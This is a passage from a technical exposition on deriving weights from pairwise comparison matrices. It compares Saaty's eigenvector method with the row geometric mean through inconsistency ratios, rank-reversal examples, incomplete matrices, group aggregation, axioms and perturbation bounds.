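Almost all of the inconsistency comes from the judgements among items 2, 3 and 4. The expert rated item 2 as three times as good as item 3, and item 3 as three times as good as item 4. Item 2 should then be nine times as good as item 4, but the expert rated it as twice as good.

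### The inconsistency ratio

Saaty turned the excess into a measure of how far the expert's judgements contradict one another. We compute it in three steps.

1. Find the eigenvalue. When the weights sum to 1, it is the sum of the column totals, each multiplied by the weight of its item. In the example, this is 1.8929 × 0.5156 + 3.8333 × 0.2634 + 8.3333 × 0.1420 + 13 × 0.0790 = 4.196.
2. Calculate the inconsistency index, (λ − n)/(n − 1). Here it is 0.1964/3 = 0.0655.
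3. Divide by the random index for matrices of the same size. For four items this is 0.884, so the inconsistency ratio is 0.074.

The random index is the average inconsistency index of a large number of matrices with random judgements. A computer fills the upper half of each matrix with numbers drawn uniformly from the 17 values of the scale (1 to 9 and the inverses of 2 to 9) and puts the inverses in the lower half. The random index rises with the number of items, from 1.109 for five to 1.486 for ten. Older tables, based on smaller samples, give 0.90 for four items, which would make the ratio 0.073.

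Saaty recommended accepting a matrix if the ratio is at most 0.1 and asking the expert to reconsider otherwise. This threshold accepts judgements that are at most a tenth as inconsistent as random ones (Brunelli, 2015, *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*). The example matrix passes. If the expert changed the doubtful 2 to a 4, the ratio would fall to 0.027.

### Criticism of the threshold

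Obata and Shiraishi object that the threshold of 0.1 has no theoretical basis. Saaty first applied it to the consistency index and later to the consistency ratio instead.

The ratio is also an average, so it can hide one bad contradiction. If we drop each item of the example in turn, the ratio for the remaining three is 0.221 without item 1, 0.028 without item 2, 0.030 without item 3 and 0.016 without item 4 (using a random index of 0.58 for three items). Items 2, 3 and 4 would fail the test by a wide margin on their own, and they pass only because the judgements involving item 1 fit. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that indices based on averages use every judgement but give no explicit information about the extremes. An index based on the worst case is better for finding the judgement to revise.

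For every three items, Waldemar Koczkodaj's index divides the smaller of the direct and indirect comparisons by the larger and subtracts the result from 1. The index is the largest of these values. The example scores 1 − 2/9 = 0.78, far above Koczkodaj's proposed threshold of 1/3. The two tests disagree about the same six judgements, and neither threshold is based on a calculation of how wrong the weights might be.

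*Geometric mean method for judgement matrices* (2014) tests the threshold against such errors. It gives a five-item matrix with an acceptable ratio of 0.08, but the paper estimates that the errors in the matrix's weights are unacceptably large.

It is also unclear whether 0.1 means the same thing for every number of items. Obata and Shiraishi propose that an index should equal the average of its values for the matrices that remain after we remove one item at a time. In their tests on 3,000 random matrices of each size from four to seven, the ratio came close to this average for five or more items, but not for four. If we measure each disagreement by x + 1/x − 2, where x is the indirect comparison divided by the direct one, the average of Koczkodaj-style comparisons over all groups of three has the property exactly.

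### The row geometric mean

The main alternative to the eigenvector is the geometric mean of each row, which needs no iteration. We multiply the n entries of each row, take the n-th root, and scale the results to sum to 1. In the example the row products are 56, 3, 1/4 and 1/42, and their fourth roots are 2.736, 1.316, 0.707 and 0.393. Dividing by their sum gives the percentages in the last column of the table, 53.1, 25.5, 13.7 and 7.6. These weights minimise the sum of the squared differences between log aᵢⱼ and log(wᵢ/wⱼ), so the method is also called logarithmic least squares.

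For three items the two methods always agree. To see this, let w be the row geometric mean and define εᵢⱼ as before. Dividing out the weights makes the product of each row of ε equal to 1. If ε₁₂ = t, then ε₁₃ must be 1/t, and the inverses and the other row products determine the rest:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | t | 1/t |
| 2 | 1/t | 1 | t |
| 3 | t | 1/t | 1 |

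Every row sums to 1 + t + 1/t, so w satisfies the eigenvector condition λ = Σⱼ εᵢⱼ and is also the Perron eigenvector. With four or more items, equal row products don't imply equal row sums, so the methods can differ when the matrix is inconsistent.

### Saaty's reasons for the eigenvector

Saaty argues that multiplying the matrix by the weights must return weights in the same proportions, as with the scores in the peer setting. This requirement is harder to defend for pairwise comparisons, because the items compared are only units of measurement, whereas citations between journals act as votes.

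His second argument concerns indirect comparisons. An item's row sum measures how strongly it dominates the others in one step. An item can also dominate another in two steps, by way of a third. In the example, item 2 against item 4 gives 1/2 × 7 = 3.5 through item 1 and 3 × 3 = 9 through item 3. Squaring the matrix adds up all such routes, cubing it adds up the routes with three steps, and so on. Saaty scales the row sums of each power to sum to 1 and averages them over all lengths:

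| Steps | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 16.9 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 27.1 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 26.4 | 14.1 | 8.0 |
| Limit | 51.6 | 26.3 | 14.2 | 7.9 |

As the average includes longer and longer routes, it converges to the Perron eigenvector. But the share of each route length in the average shrinks to zero, so direct judgements and short routes influence the result no more than routes of a million steps do.

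Saaty also argues that the method is stable. The columns of a consistent matrix are multiples of one another, so all its eigenvalues but one are 0. The remaining one is n, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal. Since the Perron eigenvalue is well separated from the others, small changes in the judgements change it and its eigenvector only slightly, and an expert who is nearly consistent gets nearly the right weights. This is a good reason to trust the method for such experts, but the row geometric mean also changes smoothly with the judgements and returns the true weights in the consistent case. Bozóki and Csató list several faults of the eigenvector that the geometric mean avoids, which the next section discusses.

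### Why the columns stay as they are

Column normalisation corrects for experts who hand out more points than others, but in a pairwise comparison matrix the column totals reflect the strength of the items. A strong item has a low total because few items are much better than it. If the matrix is consistent, multiplying each column by its item's weight exactly offsets the differences in totals, so every column contributes the same amount to the result.

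In the example, the four columns supply between 23% and 28% of the total. If we normalised the columns and used the invariant method, the column for item 1 would supply 52% and the column for item 4 only 9%. The weights would become 52.1, 26.6, 12.7 and 8.6. Nothing justifies such unequal shares, since the same expert made all the judgements and comparisons with a weak item are not obviously less reliable. Normalisation is harmless if the matrix is consistent, because every column then becomes the list of true weights.

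### When some comparisons are missing

An expert may not have time to compare every pair, and in sport many pairs never play each other. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, describe an application to the 2010 Chess Olympiad, where 149 teams played only 810 of the 11,026 possible matches.

Harker's method extends the eigenvector method to missing judgements. If the missing judgement of item i against item j agreed with the weights, it would be wᵢ/wⱼ, and multiplying it by wⱼ would give wᵢ. We get the same term by writing 0 for the missing entry and adding 1 to the diagonal entry of that row. Deleting the doubtful judgement of item 2 against item 4 gives the rows (1, 2, 4, 7), (1/2, 2, 3, 0), (1/4, 1/3, 1, 3) and (1/7, 0, 1/3, 2). The weights are 50.2, 31.2, 13.0 and 5.6, so item 2 is now 5.6 times as good as item 4.

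Logarithmic least squares needs no adjustment, because we can add up the squared differences over the known judgements. It estimates the missing one as 5.61, the geometric mean of the indirect comparisons 3.5 and 9. A third approach fills the gaps with the numbers that make the Perron eigenvalue as small as possible. *On the coincidence of optimal completions for small pairwise comparison matrices* (2022) proves that for four items this always gives the same estimates as logarithmic least squares. For five items the two methods can differ, and Csató and Bozóki give an example in which the estimates are 0.1705 by least squares and 0.1798 by minimizing the eigenvalue.

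Suppose we draw a point for each item and a line for each comparison. Least squares and the smallest-eigenvalue approach each have a unique answer if and only if the lines connect all the points. If the lines leave two separate groups, we can multiply all the weights in one group by any number without affecting the fit. Harker's matrix is also irreducible if and only if the lines connect all the points.

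When n − 1 comparisons connect all n items, the weights fit every judgement exactly. There are no extra judgements to check them against, so a mistake affects the weights without being detected.

With fewer comparisons there are fewer possible contradictions, so the random index must fall too. For four items it drops from 0.884 to 0.583 with one missing comparison and to 0.306 with two. The matrix without the doubtful judgement has a ratio of 0.032. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) shows that the pattern of the missing comparisons matters as well as their number.

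The adjusted index can also catch mistakes while the expert is still answering. Csató and Bozóki describe a person who compared six summer houses in 15 steps. The ratio stayed below 0.1 throughout with the ordinary random index, but with the adjusted index it jumped after the seventh answer, which rated one house seven times as good as another.

Gaps in the comparisons can also produce rankings that contradict the expert's judgements. In one of Csató and Bozóki's examples, the expert compares 11 of the 21 pairs among seven items, using the same ratio each time, and the preferences contain no circles. Least squares ranks item 2 above item 1, even though the expert preferred item 1. Csató and Bozóki recommend filling the gaps so that the worst contradiction among any three items is as small as possible, then the second worst, and so on. When the judgements contain no circles and all use the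 same ratio, this guarantees that the weights respect every stated preference.

### Tests against known quantities

We can test the method on items whose true ratios we know. *Validation examples of the analytic hierarchy process and analytic network process* (2007) scales the known measurements to sum to 1 and compares them with the weights derived from the judgements. In a standard exercise, people compare the areas of five figures by eye. To measure agreement, we divide each derived weight by the true one, average these ratios, and multiply by the average of their inverses. The result is 1 for a perfect match and larger otherwise.

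von Solms (2011), in *Validity of the AHP/ANP*, lists such examples among the arguments for the method's validity, along with its wide use. Popularity is weak evidence, since a decision maker seldom learns what the right weights were. The examples are better evidence, but they mostly report successes and so don't show how often the method fails. They also concern quantities such as area, where "three times as large" has a definite meaning. It is less clear what makes one house's neighbourhood three times as good as another's.

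Such tests also cannot easily distinguish the eigenvector from the alternatives. For the four items in the example, the measure of agreement between the eigenvector and the row geometric mean is 1.001, so a test would need very accurate judgements to favour one over the other.

### Weighting the criteria of a rubric

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the expert. They grade answers from language models against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets. Another model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's grade is the total weight of the criteria it meets. With equal weights, an answer that names the wrong capital of France can beat a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

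To find better weights, a model decides which of two criteria matters more for the question. It sees each pair in both orders, and if the decisions differ, the pair counts as a tie. All pairs that aren't ties get the same fixed ratio, so the model doesn't have to estimate how many times more important one criterion is than the other. If the inconsistency ratio is too high, the model repeats all the comparisons, given its earlier decisions and reasons. The new matrix replaces the old one only if its inconsistency ratio is lower.

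A fixed ratio makes judgements inconsistent even when the decisions behind them don't contradict each other. If the ratio is 3 and the model puts three criteria in a clear order, the most important should be judged 9 times as important as the least, but the fixed ratio makes it 3 times. The inconsistency ratio is then 0.12, above Saaty's threshold, so Yang and colleagues treat it as a relative measure of contradiction. They also prove that the eigenvector gives the right order whenever the decisions contain no contradictions, whatever the fixed ratio.

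Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks with pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. On every benchmark, the weighted grades picked the better answer more often than equal weights did, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Skipping the consistency check and revision reduced accuracy on five of the benchmarks and made no difference on the sixth. The gains may be slightly overstated, because they chose the fixed ratio and the threshold separately for each benchmark. The experiments also don't compare the eigenvector with the row geometric mean, so they are evidence for comparing criteria in pairs more than for using the eigenvector to turn the comparisons into weights.

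## Where pairwise eigenvector weights go wrong, and the geometric mean alternative

When the eigenvector and the row geometric mean give different weights, most of the evidence counts against the eigenvector. Bozóki and Csató list five desirable properties that the eigenvector can violate and the row geometric mean never does. Both methods share a sixth fault, which is that adding or removing an item can reorder the others.

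### Asking how much worse instead of how much better

An expert could just as well judge how many times worse one item is than another. The answers would form the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Its Perron eigenvector, which is the left eigenvector of the original matrix, measures how bad the items are, and inverting its entries gives weights again. The opinions haven't changed, so these weights should match the original ones. They do when the judgements are consistent, but not always otherwise. For the four-item matrix of the previous section, the weights in percent are:

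| Item | Eigenvector | Inverse left eigenvector | Row geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Each eigenvector weight is proportional to a weighted sum of the entries in its row, so large entries dominate. Inverting the judgements makes the small entries large, so other judgements dominate. The row geometric mean does not have this bias, because inverting every entry in a row also inverts their product.

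Johnson, Beine and Wang pointed out in 1979 that the eigenvector and the inverse left eigenvector can rank the same items differently. In their four-item example, the eigenvector puts item 4 above item 1, by 22.7 to 18.4, while the inverse left eigenvector puts item 1 above item 4, by 20.1 to 19.3. The inconsistency ratio of that matrix is 0.33, far above Saaty's threshold of 0.1. They also generated 364 random matrices for six items, and the two rankings differed in 164 of them.

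Csató (2022) ran a larger test in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*. He built consistent matrices from random weights, shifted every judgement by a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 steps on the scale, and collected 18 million matrices for four to nine items. With seven or more items and a consistency ratio near 0.1, the rank correlation between the two orders was about 0.9, so they disagreed on roughly one pair in twenty.

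Some reversals occur at tiny levels of inconsistency. In one of Csató's matrices, with a ratio of 0.0007, the eigenvector gives items 1 and 3 weights of 15.042 and 15.037, while the inverse left eigenvector gives them 15.036 and 15.049. This reversal is harmless because the two items are practically tied. The reversal in a five-item matrix with a ratio of 0.099, just inside the threshold, is harder to dismiss. The eigenvector puts item 5 first, with 38.1 against 33.2 for item 2, while the inverse left eigenvector puts item 2 first, with 37.8 against 33.4 for item 5.

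### Stronger numbers for the same preferences

Experts often state preferences in words, which somebody then has to convert to numbers. If we raise every judgement to the same positive power, for example by squaring them so that 2 becomes 4 and 3 becomes 9, every preference keeps its direction and the judgements keep their order of strength. Scale invariance requires that the ranking also stay the same. The row geometric mean satisfies this requirement because each row's geometric mean is raised to the same power as the judgements.

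Genest, Lapointe and Drury showed in 1993 that the eigenvector can fail. In their example, six chess players each play the others once, and the matrix contains p for a win and 1/p for a loss. Players 1 and 3 win four games each, players 2, 5 and 6 win two each, and player 4 wins one, against player 1.

| Player | Wins | Eigenvector, p = 2 | Eigenvector, p = 5 | Geometric mean, p = 2 | Geometric mean, p = 5 |
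|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 22.9 | 26.9 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| 2, 5 and 6, each | 2 | 14.3 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 6.2 |

When p exceeds about 3.4, player 4 overtakes three players who each won twice as many games as he did and beat him. His one win is against the top player, and for large p this entry outweighs everything else in his row. The inconsistency ratio is about 0.5 at that point, so the matrix fails Saaty's threshold. But the matrix for p = 2 also fails, with a ratio of 0.14, and game results can't be revised to make them more consistent.

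The same fault appears in real data. Petróczy and Csató (2019), in *Revenue allocation in Formula One*, propose dividing the prize money, about a billion dollars in 2019, by pairwise comparison. They count how often a car of team i finished ahead of a car of team j over the season, at most four times per race, and divide by the count in the other direction. They raise this ratio to a power that controls how unequal the shares are. Changing the power should change the size of the gaps between teams but not their order. With eigenvector weights for the 2014 season, however, McLaren gets more than Ferrari once the power exceeds 0.11, and more than Williams once it exceeds 1.5. With the row geometric mean, Ferrari gets more than McLaren for every power.

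The eigenvector and the geometric mean rank items in the same order when the judgements are raised to a small enough power, unless the geometric mean has ties. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, conjectured this from simulations, and a short calculation confirms it. A judgement raised to the power k is e^(kb), where b is the logarithm of the original judgement. For small k this is about 1 + kb. If vᵢ is the average of the b's in row i, the numbers 1 + kvᵢ satisfy the eigenvector equation up to terms in k². The vᵢ are the logarithms of the row geometric means, so the order is the same.

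We can't tell from either example how often this happens, and Bozóki and Csató cite no simulation that measures it. The risk is greatest when someone picks the numbers arbitrarily, as Yang and colleagues did with their fixed ratio for rubric criteria. They proved that this ratio doesn't affect the order, but only for decisions without circles.

### Improving one judgement can lower an item

If an expert raises a judgement in an item's favour, the item shouldn't fall behind any item it was level with or ahead of, and its share of the total weight shouldn't shrink. Csató and Petróczy (2019), in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*, call these requirements rank monotonicity and weight monotonicity. The row geometric mean meets both, because the change raises the product of the favoured item's row, lowers the product of the other item's row and leaves the remaining rows unchanged.

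Their counterexample for the eigenvector has six items. When the judgement of item 1 against item 2 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, item 1's weight falls from 6.96% to 6.95%, and item 5's weight rises from 6.91% to 6.99%. Item 5 overtakes item 1, although no judgement involving item 5 has changed.

The reciprocal entry causes this. Raising item 1's rating against item 2 also lowers item 2's rating against item 1, so item 2 loses weight. Item 3 loses weight too, because the expert judged it five times as good as item 2 and more than half of its row total comes from that entry. Item 1 gets about two thirds of its total from being eight times as good as item 3. The result from Boldi and colleagues that a new vote can't lower an item's position doesn't apply here, because it concerns a change to one entry, and changing a comparison in a pairwise matrix always changes two.

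To see how often this happens, Csató and Petróczy moved single judgements up to the next value on the scale. They tried this on every possible matrix for four items and found no violation. In random samples of 5 to 10 million matrices for each larger size, rank monotonicity failed for 0.47% of the matrices with five items, rising to 1.05% with ten. Weight monotonicity failed for at most 0.08%. They found no violation in any matrix with an inconsistency ratio below 0.2.

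This is reassuring for small matrices, but it is weaker evidence for large ones, because random judgements about many items are almost never close to consistent. Of 100 million random matrices for ten items, only 41,826 had a ratio below 0.5, and 80 of those violated rank monotonicity.

### Other weights that fit every judgement at least as well

Weights are efficient if no other weights fit every judgement at least as well and at least one better. Eigenvector weights can be inefficient even for the modest four-item matrix. The expert judged item 1 to be 2, 4 and 7 times as good as the others, while the eigenvector's ratios are lower, at 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52. Raising item 1's weight by about 2.2% changes these to 2, 3.71 and 6.66 and leaves the ratios among the other items unchanged, so the new weights fit three judgements better and none worse. Rescaled to sum to 100, they are 52.1, 26.0,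 14.0 and 7.8.

To find such cases, we draw an arrow from item i to item j if i's weight divided by j's is at least as large as the expert's judgement of that ratio. The weights are efficient exactly when every item can reach every other along the arrows, which is the same condition we used to test whether a matrix is irreducible. In the example, no arrow leaves item 1, so the weights are inefficient.

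The row geometric mean is always efficient, by the same test. Let εᵢⱼ again be the judgement divided by the ratio of the weights, so that there is an arrow from i to j when εᵢⱼ is at most 1. Suppose no arrow leaves some group of items. Then εᵢⱼ is above 1 for every i in the group and every j outside it. When all the ε's in the group's rows are multiplied, the pairs inside the group cancel because εⱼᵢ = 1/εᵢⱼ, so the product is above 1. But under the row geometric mean the product of each row is exactly 1, which is a contradiction. Furtado and Johnson note that weighted geometric means of the columns are efficient too.

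Eigenvector weights can be inefficient at any level of inconsistency above zero. Suppose an expert judges item 1 to be p times as good as each of three others, and judges those three in a circle, each 1.1 times as good as the next. By symmetry the three get equal weights, but the eigenvector makes item 1 only 0.998p times as good as each of them, although the expert said p every time. The inconsistency ratio is 0.003, and the same problem occurs if 1.1 is replaced by any smaller ratio above 1.

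Bozóki and Csató report simulations of 50,000 random matrices of each size, in which about 10% of the eigenvectors were inefficient for four, five and six items, and fewer than 1% for 17 or more. The eigenvector is efficient when changing one or two judgements would make the matrix consistent. *Efficient weight vectors from pairwise comparison matrices* (2016) proves that it is always weakly efficient, meaning that no other weights can fit every judgement strictly better.

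The improvement in the example is small and doesn't change the order. The row geometric mean is efficient, but it doesn't fit every judgement better than the eigenvector does. It puts item 1 at 2.08 times item 2, which is further from the expert's 2 than the eigenvector's 1.96. When two items are close, though, an improvement can change the order. In a matrix from *Efficiency analysis of simple perturbed pairwise comparison matrices* (2015), the expert judges items 1 and 2 to be equal. The eigenvector ranks item 1 higher, although raising item 2 to the same weight fits the judgements better.

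### Combining several experts

When several experts each fill in a matrix, we can either combine the matrices and derive weights from the result, or derive each expert's weights and combine those.

To combine the experts' matrices, we take the geometric mean of corresponding entries, because an arithmetic mean would break the rule that opposite entries are reciprocals. If one expert judges X to be four times as good as Y and another judges Y to be four times as good as X, the arithmetic mean of 4 and 1/4 would make each item 2.125 times as good as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. János Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that, within a broad family of averages, only the geometric mean keeps the entries reciprocal and also multiplies the combined judgement by c whenever every expert multiplies theirs by c.

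The two routes can lead to different winners when they use the eigenvector. In an example by Pérez and Mokotoff, the first expert judges item 1 twice as good as item 3, item 2 twice as good as item 4, and item 3 twice as good as item 5, and judges all other pairs equal. The second expert's matrix is the same with items 3 and 5 swapped.

| Item | First expert | Second expert | Combined matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
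| 1 | 23.06 | 23.06 | 22.69 |
| 2 | 22.43 | 22.43 | 23.12 |
| 3 | 20.26 | 17.23 | 18.38 |
| 4 | 17.02 | 17.02 | 17.42 |
| 5 | 17.23 | 20.26 | 18.38 |

Both experts rank item 1 first, but the combined matrix ranks item 2 first, even though each expert's inconsistency ratio is only about 0.05. The reversal happens because the eigenvector method adds entries within a row. Both experts judge item 2 to be twice as good as item 4, so that entry is still 2 in the combined matrix. Each expert judges item 1 to be twice as good as a different item, so item 1's row has two entries of √2 instead. The products are equal, but 2 + 1 is more than √2 + √2. The row geometric mean uses the product, so it ties items 1 and 2 in all three matrices.

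In *Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited*, Csató (2017) traces the problem to the left and right eigenvectors. If one expert's judgements are the exact inverse of another's, their combined matrix contains only ones, so all items tie. A method that ranks item 2 above item 1 for both experts contradicts this tie. To avoid such contradictions, a method must reverse its ranking when all the judgements are inverted, and the eigenvector method doesn't guarantee this. Csató gives an example with four items and a consistency ratio of 0.06. The weights for items 1 and 2 are 32.4 and 35.0 for the first expert and 8.9 and 9.1 for the opposite expert, so item 2 ranks above item 1 for both.

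Bozóki and Csató know of no study of how often this happens. It can't happen with the row geometric mean if we also combine the experts' weights by geometric means, because both routes then multiply the same numbers in a different order.

### Adding or removing an item

Suppose an expert judges Y to be 1.2 times as good as X, X to be 4 times as good as Z, and Y to be twice as good as Z. The weights are 44.8 for X, 40.2 for Y and 15.0 for Z. X ranks first because it beats Z by more than Y does. If Z is removed, Y ranks first, because the only judgement left is that Y is better than X. The eigenvector and the row geometric mean give the same weights for three items, so both reverse the order, even though the inconsistency ratio of 0.074 is acceptable.

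A reversal like this happens because the method uses indirect evidence. The judgements about Z suggest that X is twice as good as Y, and a method that uses them can produce a ranking that contradicts the direct judgement. Removing Z removes that evidence. If the judgements were consistent, the direct and indirect evidence would agree and removing Z would change nothing.

Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, published in November, study how often weights contradict the expert's direct judgement of a pair. Removing every other item would leave only that judgement, so each contradiction is a reversal that the other items cause. They generated 50,000 random matrices for each size and counted the percentage of pairs with a contradiction:

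| Items | Eigenvector | Averaged eigenvectors | Row geometric mean | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 32.7 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 37.1 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The row geometric mean does slightly better than the other methods at every size above three. These matrices are far less consistent than a careful expert's, so the percentages are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting how often a real ranking will fail. Some contradictions are also unavoidable. If an expert prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, any ranking must contradict at least one of these judgements.

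If the expert's preferences contain no circles, some efficient weights rank every pair as the expert did. In the example with X, Y and Z, the weights 4, 4.8 and 1 do so, but they make Y 4.8 times as good as Z when the expert said twice. Furtado and Johnson also show that efficient weights can always stay the same when an item is added. The new item's weight can be any number between the lowest and highest values implied by its comparisons with the old items. If X and Y have weights of 1 and 1.2, Z can have any weight from 0.25 to 0.6, and Y stays ahead of X.

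### Reversals from adding up criteria

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, adding an item can reverse the order of existing items even when the judgements are perfectly consistent. Suppose a family gives price and location equal weight. House Y is three times as good as X on price, and X is four times as good as Y on location, so X ranks first. If house Z, identical to X, then comes on the market, Y ranks above X.

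| House | Price, X and Y only | Location, X and Y only | Total | Price, with Z | Location, with Z | Total, with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.525 | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.322 |
| Y | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0.356 |
| Z | | | | 0.200 | 0.444 | 0.322 |

X was ahead of Y and is now behind because the weights on each criterion are scaled to sum to 1 and then added across criteria. The eigenvector method did not cause the reversal, since every reasonable method returns these weights from consistent judgements. X's strength is location, and Z is equally strong there, so the scaling lowers X's weight much more on location than on price.

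Belton and Gear pointed out such reversals in 1983. The next year, Saaty and Luis Vargas defended them as legitimate, arguing that an item's value can depend on which others are available, for example because a copy makes its qualities less rare. People do sometimes choose this way. A buyer who prefers a cheap car to a better one may switch after seeing a third that costs far more and is barely better than the second. The defence is convincing if the family values rarity. A family that only wants somewhere to live has no reason to think less of X because an identical house is for sale, but the calculation does not distinguish between the two families.

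Saaty also introduced a variant that divides the weights on each criterion by the largest weight instead of by their sum. X and Y then score 0.667 and 0.625 with or without the copy. But adding a new house with the same price weight as X and twice its location weight lowers X to 0.417 and Y to 0.563, so Y overtakes X again. Multiplying the weights across criteria instead of adding them removes the problem. With equal criteria, X scores √(1 × 4) = 2 and Y scores √(3 × 1) = 1.73, and no third house can change that ratio.

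### Axioms that lead to the geometric mean

Bozóki and Csató cite several axiomatic results in favour of the row geometric mean, the earliest by Fichtner in 1984. One set of three requirements is enough to single it out, and the proof is short:

- Consistent judgements return the weights they came from.
- The weights don't depend on the items' names.
- If we multiply two matrices entry by entry, their weights multiply too.

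The eigenvector meets the first two. The third ensures that combining the experts' matrices and combining their weights give the same answer.

Dividing every judgement by the corresponding ratio of row geometric means leaves a table in which each row has a product of 1. By the first and third requirements, the weights of the original matrix are the row geometric means multiplied by the weights of this table, so we only need to show that all items tie in it. Tran shows that such a table is an entry-by-entry product of simpler tables, each built around three items. In each simpler table, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same factor, and all other entries are 1.

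Within one circle, X, Y and Z must have equal weights, since renaming them in rotation changes nothing. The remaining items must also have weights equal to one another. Swapping the names of Y and Z turns the circle into its inverse, so the inverse has the same weights. The circle multiplied by its inverse is a table of ones, in which all items tie. Each item's squared weight is therefore the same, so all the weights are equal. The circles thus contribute nothing to the ranking, which leaves only the row geometric mean.

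Boldi, Luongo and Vigna object that axioms in general come close to assuming the answer, and a critic could say the same of the third requirement. Milder requirements, such as the two kinds of monotonicity, don't single out one method. Csató and Petróczy note that adding up the entries of each row also satisfies both.

### Saaty's arguments and the averaged eigenvectors

Saaty's first argument for the right eigenvector is that multiplying the matrix by the weights should return the same proportions. The left eigenvector has this property too when the question is how much worse one item is than another, so the argument is no reason to prefer either eigenvector.

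His second argument is that the eigenvector takes indirect comparisons into account. The row geometric mean does so as well. Its ratio between items i and j is

wᵢ/wⱼ = (Πₖ aᵢₖaₖⱼ)^(1/n)

Each factor compares i with j through some item k, and when k is i or j the factor is the direct judgement. The ratio is thus a geometric mean that counts the direct judgement twice and each route through one other item once. For items 2 and 4 of the four-item matrix, the ratio of the row geometric means is the fourth root of 2 × 2 × 3.5 × 9, which is 3.35. The eigenvector also uses longer routes, but it adds them, which makes it depend on how we phrase the question.

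His stability argument applies equally to the row geometric mean, so it doesn't favour the eigenvector, though it is a reason not to worry about old results from careful experts. Most of the faults shrink as the judgements become more consistent, and for the four-item matrix the two methods' weights differ by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Someone who wants to keep using eigenvectors can take the geometric mean of the right and inverse left eigenvectors. This removes the first fault, because rephrasing the question only swaps the two vectors. It also removes the fourth, since *Analysis of natural cardinal ranking vectors for pairwise comparisons* (2024) proves that this mean is always efficient. For the four-item matrix it gives 53.1, 25.5, 13.8 and 7.6, almost exactly the row geometric mean. Csató found in simulations that the row geometric mean lies nearly halfway between the two eigenvectors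 when the inconsistency ratio is below 0.1.

But the average doesn't remove the second fault. For the chess players with p = 2, it puts player 3 about 5% above player 1, whereas the row geometric mean ties them. If we multiply all of player 1's ratios by 1.02, he is still behind player 3. Raising all the judgements to a small enough power then puts him ahead, because for small powers the average follows the row geometric mean. Averaging also takes two eigenvector calculations to get close to what one product per row gives directly.

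### How far apart two methods can be

Tran proves that for any two rankings of the same four or more items, there is a matrix of pairwise judgements for which the eigenvector gives the first ranking and the row geometric mean gives the second. The same holds if we replace either method with the tropical eigenvector. We get its weights by raising each judgement to the power k, computing the eigenvector, taking the kth root of each weight, and letting k go to infinity.

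We can see why from the four-item matrix. Dividing its judgements by the ratios of the row geometric means gives a table in which all four items have the same row geometric mean, while the eigenvector gives them weights of 23.8, 25.3, 25.4 and 25.5. We then multiply this table, entry by entry, by the consistent matrix for the weights 1, 1.0005, 1.001 and 1.0015, assigned to the items in any order. The row geometric mean now ranks the items by these assigned weights. The change is too small to affect the eigenvector's order, which remains 4, 3, 2, 1, and we can turn that into any other order by renaming the items.

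The inconsistency ratio stays at 0.074 throughout, so applying Saaty's threshold would not reveal the problem. However, the two methods disagree here about items whose weights differ by less than two percentage points. Tran's theorem shows that such matrices exist, but it does not show that experts often produce them. Tran lists the probability of disagreement under realistic errors as an open problem.

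Csató concludes from Johnson, Beine and Wang that the judgements often can't support a single order, and that it may be more honest to give a range of orders. A practical way to do this is to compute the row geometric mean and both eigenvectors, publish the geometric mean ranking, and mark as undecided any pair of items that the three don't put in the same order.

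## How errors in the judgements move the ranking

Experts make mistakes, and their valuations are often only a sample of the ones they could have given. If small changes in the valuations can reorder the items, the ranking is unreliable. For column-normalised matrices, we can bound how far the scores can move. For any matrix, we can alter the data and recompute the ranking to see how much it changes.

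### A limit on the change in the scores

Let P be a column-normalised matrix with scores r. Some experts then change their votes, which gives a matrix P′ with scores r′. Since r = Pr and r′ = P′r′,

r′ − r = P(r′ − r) + (P′ − P)r′

Measure a change by adding up the absolute changes in all the entries, and write |x| for that total. Multiplying by P reduces the distance between two lists of scores to at most c times its size, where c is the shrinking factor. The last term is an average of the changes in the columns, weighted by r′, so it is at most δ, the largest total change in any column. Therefore |r′ − r| ≤ c|r′ − r| + δ, which gives

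|r′ − r| ≤ δ/(1 − c)

Seneta published this bound in *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients* (1988). It uses the version of c that compares the columns two at a time, which Ipsen writes in *Coefficients of Ergodicity* as half the largest total difference between any two columns.

In the example with peers A, B and C, c is 0.35, so the total change in the scores is at most 1/0.65 = 1.54 times the total change in the column that changes most. If every expert moves 0.01 of its vote from C to A, each column changes by 0.02 in total and the scores become 0.515, 0.300 and 0.185. The scores change by 0.031 in total, which equals the limit of 1.54 × 0.02. If every expert instead moves 0.01 of its vote from B to A, the scores change by 0.023 in total.

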